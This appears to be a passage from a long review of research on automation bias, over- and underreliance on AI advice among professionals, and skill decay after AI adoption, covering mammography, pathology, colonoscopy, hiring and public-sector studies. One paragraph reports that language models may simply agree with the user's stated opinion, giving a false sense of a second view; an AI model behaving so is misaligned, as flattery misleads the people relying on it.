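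Shaw and Nave's data do not establish their argument that cognitive surrender goes deeper than automation bias because people stop reasoning altogether. Across the three experiments, they count 73% of consultations in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer as surrender, but this includes every case in which someone followed that answer. It would include a person who thought hard about the bat-and-ball puzzle, settled on the wrong answer of ten cents and then found that the chatbot agreed. Wharton Executive Education (2026) goes further and presents AI as a third mode of thinking, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. But an experiment that provides a chatbot with every puzzle cannot show how influential AI is in decisions elsewhere.

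The chatbot in these experiments always explained its answers, so the results cannot show whether fluent reasons are what persuades people. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to people without making their decisions more accurate. They also concluded that both very technical and very simple explanations may reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

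Language models may also agree with the person who consults them. If Ben writes that a bakery looks sound and asks whether the model agrees, a "yes" may do little more than repeat his own opinion, but he will probably feel that he has a second one. Romeo and Conti cite research suggesting that people who are confident in their judgement and understand little about AI may rely too much on models that confirm what they already believe. Shaw and Nave did not test this, because their chatbot gave its assigned answer whatever the person thought.

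People can also find it hard to guess where a language model will fail. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems solved some very hard problems but failed at some that seemed simpler. A loan officer who sees a model handle a complicated tax question well may reasonably expect it to add up a column of figures correctly, and stop checking the sums.

Office work differs from the puzzles in ways that could make people follow wrong advice more or less often. A chatbot that is wrong half the time should be easier to distrust than one that is wrong once in a hundred answers, so people may follow an even larger share of a better model's mistakes. A loan officer may follow fewer because they have training, a file of evidence and a reason to care about the result. But the officer will not find out whether each answer was right before starting the next file, unlike the people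 who became more discerning in the third experiment.

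## How often professionals follow wrong advice at work

The students in the flight experiment were not professional pilots, and Shaw and Nave's puzzles were not work tasks. Professionals have training and a reputation to protect, so they may be harder to mislead. Researchers have tested radiologists, pathologists, recruiters and others on their own kind of work, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, wrong advice reversed a correct judgement in 7% of pathologists' assessments. In another, when the software graded a mammogram wrongly, inexperienced radiologists also graded it wrongly four times out of five. Some of this variation comes from the people and the task, but much of it depends on what the researchers counted and how often they had the software give wrong advice.

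### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves, as Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The first ten grades were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

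| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three percentage points of each other, so a hospital would barely notice the difference in skill as long as its software was right.

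The 60-point drop among beginners overstates the harm done by wrong advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, and the radiologists would have misjudged some of the images with wrong suggestions anyway. The software was also wrong on 30% of the test images, far more often than a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the result.

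A smaller experiment in Milan came closer to isolating the harm. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly altered some of the software's advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct reading in 61 of 180 (34%) when they made their own reading first. Forming a view beforehand therefore gave them little protection. Both rates fell by about half when the software also highlighted the part of the image behind its advice. The least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled.

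These experiments measured commission errors, but software can also mislead by flagging nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program that had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers (ten) when reading alone and 39% (between five and six) with the program.

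The same readers did better with the program on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot when working alone. Only two did so with the program, although it had placed three marks of its own. Readers may have examined the program's marks, dismissed the bad ones and searched the rest of the image less thoroughly, which would explain both the missed unmarked cancers and the drop in false alarms. The eye-tracking data support this only weakly, since on the missed cancers the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47.

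Test sets also change how radiologists behave. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of the 758 examinations showed cancer, whereas fewer than one in a hundred do in ordinary screening. The original screening radiologists had flagged 34% of these examinations. Radiologists in the study flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. With AI, they missed 23 more cancers but wrongly flagged 69 fewer healthy women. The software flagged examinations less readily than they did, and part of its effect was to bring their behaviour closer to that of radiologists in a clinic.

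### Other medical decisions

The most quoted estimate for medicine is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. It is usually cited from a 2012 review of clinical decision support studies by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, which predates all of these experiments. The increase is relative, so doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong after wrong advice. The software in the reviewed studies included prescribing alerts and programs that interpret heart traces, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

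*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes one of the few studies to measure how often professionals follow wrong advice in ordinary practice. The study examined computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or thin the blood.

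The 7% figure comes from Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this number because some genetic tests are unreliable when fewer than 25% of the cells come from the tumour. The participants judged the images first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI program. The program was accurate on about half of the images and often substantially wrong on the rest.

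The program improved the estimates on average. Without time pressure, it reduced their average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But in the 560 assessments made with the program, participants followed its advice to the wrong side of the 25% line 38 times and to the correct side 29 times.

The 7% figure is these 38 switches from right to wrong as a share of all 560 assessments. It looks low partly because the 560 include every assessment on which the program was right and could not have misled anyone. If the program had been wrong in a quarter of the assessments, for example, participants would have switched from right to wrong in 27% of the cases where that could happen. Goddard and colleagues reported a range of 6% to 11% for similar reversals in earlier medical studies. Rosbach and colleagues cite that range as agreeing with their own result.

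Participants judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown. There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. The resulting estimates were on average 28 points from the truth with the countdown and 19 points without it. With so few reversals, this difference is only suggestive.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using these models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

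Doctors who received only unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the doctors' training may have reduced the effect of flawed advice without eliminating it.

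Doctors with real patients may copy less than these results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where some specialists received a chatbot's report before seeing the patient. A statistical classifier could not distinguish their notes from those of specialists without a report, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ detectably. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also did not examine separately the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

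### Why cancer screening still improved

Software can make radiologists overlook cancers, but a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, with final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, supported using it in breast screening. The AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that decided whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

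Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and had 44% less reading to do. They detected 80.5% of the cancers present, up from 73.8%, and raised no more false alarms. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), though this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

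This is compatible with the experiments, because the benefit depends on how often the software is right. Suppose it flags 90% of cancers, and radiologists catch 85% of those instead of the 75% they would catch without it. Suppose also that their detection rate for the 10% it misses falls from 71% to 39%, as in the English experiment. Overall detection still rises from about 75% to 80%. Women whose cancers the software misses are worse off, but they are a smaller group than the women whose cancers it flags.

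*Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, a net gain of about nine correct diagnoses in 100. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two diagnoses in 100, to automation bias.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

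Underreliance is also common among professionals, and its harm is easier to overlook because nobody blames the software for advice that a doctor rejected. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz studied it in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the experiment, 180 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Depending on the case, they saw AI predictions, the patient's history, both or neither.

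According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the patient's history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray looks like pneumonia to both a radiologist and the software, the software's opinion adds less than the opinion of someone who had examined the patient. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them share it.

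A second Swedish screening trial found signs of the same thing in real decisions. Two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of almost 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists met to discuss whether to recall the woman for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the outcomes.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
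|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Women flagged only by the AI were the least likely to be recalled, but 22% of those recalled had cancer, several times the rate among recalled women flagged only by radiologists. The rate was presumably lower among the AI-flagged women who were not recalled, because the radiologists would have recalled the most suspicious cases. But when two radiologists had flagged a woman, they recalled her more than half the time, and one in forty of the women recalled this way had cancer. It would be surprising if the next most suspicious cases on the AI's list had a lower rate than that. Radiologists may have recalled few of the AI-flagged women because they mistrusted the AI, but Karin Dembrower's team, which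 ran the study, also suggested that the AI may respond to signs that radiologists find hard to see.

Doctors have missed out on good advice from language models too. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

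Many radiologists say they discount software that disagrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Half said they trusted a program for detecting brain bleeds when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A doctor who trusts the program only when it agrees gains little from it except confidence. However, what people do can differ from what they say they do, as it did for the pilots in the previous section.

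### Public agencies and courts

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made personnel decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

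Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested only whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. People who accept advice from both without checking would show no difference. Similarly, Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. People may therefore give machines no special authority in such cases. But an employer who wants errors caught has much the same problem whether staff defer to software in particular or to any adviser.

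In the second Dutch experiment, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers suspect this had made the participants more alert to discrimination.

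*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program helps them by scoring each child's risk, but a technical fault had given it wrong data and made some scores wrong. Staff followed the program's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault, and even in cases where overriding the recommendation needed a supervisor's approval.

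This study is some of the best evidence that people can supervise software, because the cases, the errors and the consequences were all real. The staff also had information the faulty score did not reflect, including what the caller had said and the records they could look up. They missed some wrong scores, and the study shows only that they overrode wrong scores more often than right ones.

Judges in Virginia also departed from a program's advice, for reasons that had less to do with its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after the state gave judges a score for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use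 the scores less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose age gave them high scores. If the only aim is to predict crime, this is underreliance. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. The judges may have believed the score and decided that something else mattered more. Before an organisation counts an override as a mistake, it has to know whether the person had the same goal that the software was designed to serve.

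### Recruiters, consultants and hiring managers

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better software makes professionals less careful in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with help from an AI program. Some knew their program was very accurate, and others knew theirs was less accurate. Recruiters with the better program spent less time on each application, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse program. The more experienced recruiters produced this pattern, which the models of vigilance described earlier predict.

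The better program could have made the recruiters less accurate only if they relied on it at the wrong times. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been as accurate as the program, and more accurate than anyone who accepted every recommendation from the worse one. So the result depends on the difference in accuracy between the two programs, and a large enough improvement in the software would probably outweigh the recruiters' loss of effort.

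In another field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) reports that on work suited to the model, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that graders rated much higher. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the figures in a spreadsheet were misleading without details from interview notes. About 84% of consultants without AI solved this problem, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it.

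The consultants could have found the answer, since most of their colleagues did. But the researchers chose the problem because the model would fail on it, so the 19 points don't measure how often consultants meet such problems at work. Newer models would probably solve this one, but consultants would still have to recognise the problems those models can't solve, which may look no different from the others.

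Overruling software can also lead to worse decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner.

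These managers had met the applicants and presumably thought they had seen something the test could not measure. They might have been choosing people who would do better work even if they left earlier, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the limited data on output. Such a company would have hired better by giving managers less discretion, the opposite of what the child-welfare study suggests.

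### When people and software do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis helps explain why these studies had different results. Across 370 comparisons from its 106 experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by an average of 0.23. Like Ben's bank, an organisation may therefore find that software helps its staff but that the software would do better without them.

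People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who know birds can tell when the software has made a poor guess, but those who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the software, so many of their corrections introduce errors.

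Combinations had performance losses in tasks that required a decision, but did relatively better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Only a minority of the experiments covered creative tasks.

These experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so very few used a model as recent as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the pattern still holds, people's corrections will make results worse on more tasks as software improves. But newer systems may also be better at indicating when they are unsure, which would help people choose what to correct.

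### What predicts each kind of error

How often professionals follow wrong advice seems to depend most on how hard the advice is to check, which Romeo and Conti also stressed. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, while checking a model's diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped with finding tumours and polyps but not clearly with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the explanation directly. The explanation does not cover cases where the program fails to mark a problem. Readers in the English experiment could have found the unmarked cancers only by searching the whole image as carefully as they had without the program.

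Less experienced people also overrelied more on the software, both in the two mammogram experiments that compared readers by experience and among the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the program, to 1, for adopting its answer. The average was about 0.5, and they estimated from their model that people with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters are a reason not to treat seniority as a safeguard, since experienced people may also be the quickest to decide that a good tool needs no supervision.

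Pathologists who were more confident in their estimates before they saw the program's relied on it less, while those who were more confident with its help relied on it more. The second result may mean that agreeing with a program makes people feel confident. Reliance also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

People are more likely to ignore good advice when the software raises many false alarms, contradicts their first impression, or responds to signs they cannot see. They also depart from the advice when they have goals the software leaves out, as the judges did, although that is not always an error.

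People overrule software more readily when they have information of their own, but only some kinds of information improve their decisions. Child-welfare staff who could check a score against a family's records overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. Hiring managers relied on their impressions of applicants, and those who overrode the software most often hired people who left sooner. A bank deciding whether to let its loan officers overrule a program would need to know which group they resemble. It could find out by recording their overrides and tracking what happens to those loans.

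The same people can both reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. When the program contradicted the pathologists, they usually stayed on their original side of the 25% threshold, whether or not the program was right, yet more than half of the switches they did make were mistakes. Telling them to trust the program less would have prevented some of the 38 harmful switches, but also some of the 29 useful ones.

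## How experienced workers lose skills they stop using

Bainbridge warned that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running them manually. How long such skills last depends partly on the kind of skill and partly on how much work people still do unaided.

### Which skills fade first

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill after a period without use. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 measurements of this loss from 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. People tested immediately after training had lost almost nothing, but those who had gone more than a year without practice scored 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap would do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training.

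People retained physical skills better than cognitive ones, and skills that depend on speed better than those that depend on accuracy. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the greatest losses in tasks with moderate mental demands and almost no physical demands. Judging whether a bakery can carry its debts is mental work in which accuracy matters more than speed, so a loan officer's skill is probably the type that fades faster.

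A common explanation distinguishes declarative knowledge (facts a person can state) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). A new loan officer knows that a one-off insurance payout is not regular income, but has to remember to subtract it. After several hundred files, the officer does this without thinking. People easily lose facts and sequences of steps that they don't use, and someone who forgets one step of a calculation may be unable to finish it. Practised movements last longer, partly because the person gets constant feedback. A cyclist who wobbles after ten years off a bicycle feels the wobble and corrects it, but a loan officer who forgets an adjustment gets a wrong total with no sign of the error.

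The two distinctions don't match exactly. A radiologist who sees at a glance that a shadow is suspicious is using procedural knowledge for a cognitive task, and the meta-analyses are a weak guide to how fast this kind of perception fades. They also mainly cover people who train for a task and then stop doing it, whereas a doctor with decades of practice may still work unaided on some days. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,344 results from 457 reports, adds that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most of which retested people after short gaps.

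### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, so they are an obvious group to test for skill loss. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Margondai and colleagues treat this pattern as the best-established model of how automation affects skill.

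Airline pilots still take off by hand and usually land by hand, while the flight computer does nearly all the navigation. This may be why their hand-flying skills have lasted better than their navigation skills. The difference also fits the general finding that cognitive skills fade faster than manual ones, but practice is a simpler explanation.

Pilots get worse at flying by hand when they do less of it. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots' manual flying performance in a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. These results are compatible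 with Casner's, because a pilot can be less precise than a colleague and still fly acceptably.

None of these researchers tracked individual pilots as they practised less. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in other ways, including the aircraft they fly, so practice may not explain the whole gap between them.

### The fall in Polish colonoscopies

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test, because clinics can compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after they start using AI. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI software analyses the live video and marks suspected growths on the screen.

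Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the equipment switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without it in the three months after. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

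The results from days with the software are harder to explain. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than the 22.4% on days without it but less than the 28.4% before they had any AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If it helped the Polish doctors nearly as much, their rate with it should have risen well above 28.4%. Either their own searching had got so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

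The patients in the study differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later unaided patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, though more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). They could not adjust for differences that the clinics had not recorded, and they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou points out could have a large effect on detection.

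The fall was very uneven. The detection rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The five women, who had started with an unusually high rate, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. People who score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at those clinics. It would not explain why the overall average fell, unless the software happened to arrive after an unusually good three months.

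Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two related measures that did not fall significantly. Both results are still compatible with a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but doctors find so few of them that the data cannot rule out a 20% fall.

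If the fall is real, trials of the software may have made it look better than it is. Doctors in these trials often do both the assisted and the unassisted examinations, so using AI might have made their unassisted work worse. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI. Budzyń and two of the other researchers later called their study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

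### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate rose for three of them and fell for three. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant decline either.

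The odds ratio for the experienced group was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. It overlaps with the interval for the adjusted Polish result, which runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill.

The Norwegian doctors may also have depended little on the software. With it on, the experienced group found polyps in 26.7% of patients, no more than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the tool effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who ignores the software keeps searching as before, so there is no reason for their skill to fade.

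Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland mainly to timing. The Polish doctors switched between aided and unaided days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software entirely by the final comparison. Any harm may therefore be temporary. The last Norwegian phase covers about 50 to 260 colonoscopies per experienced doctor, so a dip in detection that lasted only the first twenty or so would barely change the average for the whole phase.

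A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors' progress with a running total that shows whether someone is doing better or worse than expected. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change there. Like the doctors in Poland, these doctors had AI for only some of their patients, but their unaided detection did not decline.

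Over three years, doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a more serious problem. Doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so distraction seems unlikely to have hidden half of them. The patients in the two sets of rooms may instead have differed in ways the matching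 missed, which would weaken both the study's reassuring result and the alarming one.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Poland | Norway | Japan |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | Novices excluded |
| What counted as a detection | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| How doctors used AI | On some days | For one phase, then not at all | In half the rooms |
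| Time covered after AI arrived | About 3 months | One phase with AI, one after it | Up to 3 years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (experienced group) | No decline |

The difference in measures also matters, because many adenomas are smaller than 5 mm and only the Polish measure counts them. If using AI mainly makes doctors careless about these tiny growths, the Polish measure would fall but the Norwegian one would not. The harm to patients would then be smaller than a six-point drop suggests, since such growths are the least likely to be dangerous.

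Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors may find fewer adenomas unaided within months of getting AI, but this does not happen everywhere, and there is no good evidence that the loss lasts. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a "signal", a grade for results from a single study or a design open to confounding. The Norwegian and Japanese results support keeping that grade, though neither is strong enough to rule out a small loss.

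### Lost skill or lost effort

Skill decay is an odd explanation for the Polish result. After AI arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, so they never stopped practising. The analysis includes an average of only 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, though it left out others they did. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be strange for them to lose their skill at finding adenomas that quickly when Japanese doctors with up to three years of exposure to AI did not.

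Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In a letter with the same title as the Budzyń study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once software does it reliably and give their attention to something else. For instance, a doctor might scan each frame less closely but take more care to expose hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

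Effort can fall within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

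| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI assistant could pass this test without being able to do fractions. This removed about a quarter of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI. In the second experiment, everyone took a screening test before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

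Giving up explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest comes from wrong answers by people who did try. They may have tried less hard, or they may have been out of practice compared with the other group, who had just worked through all the earlier problems by themselves. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, but a quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to do fractions.

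How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who used it mainly for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

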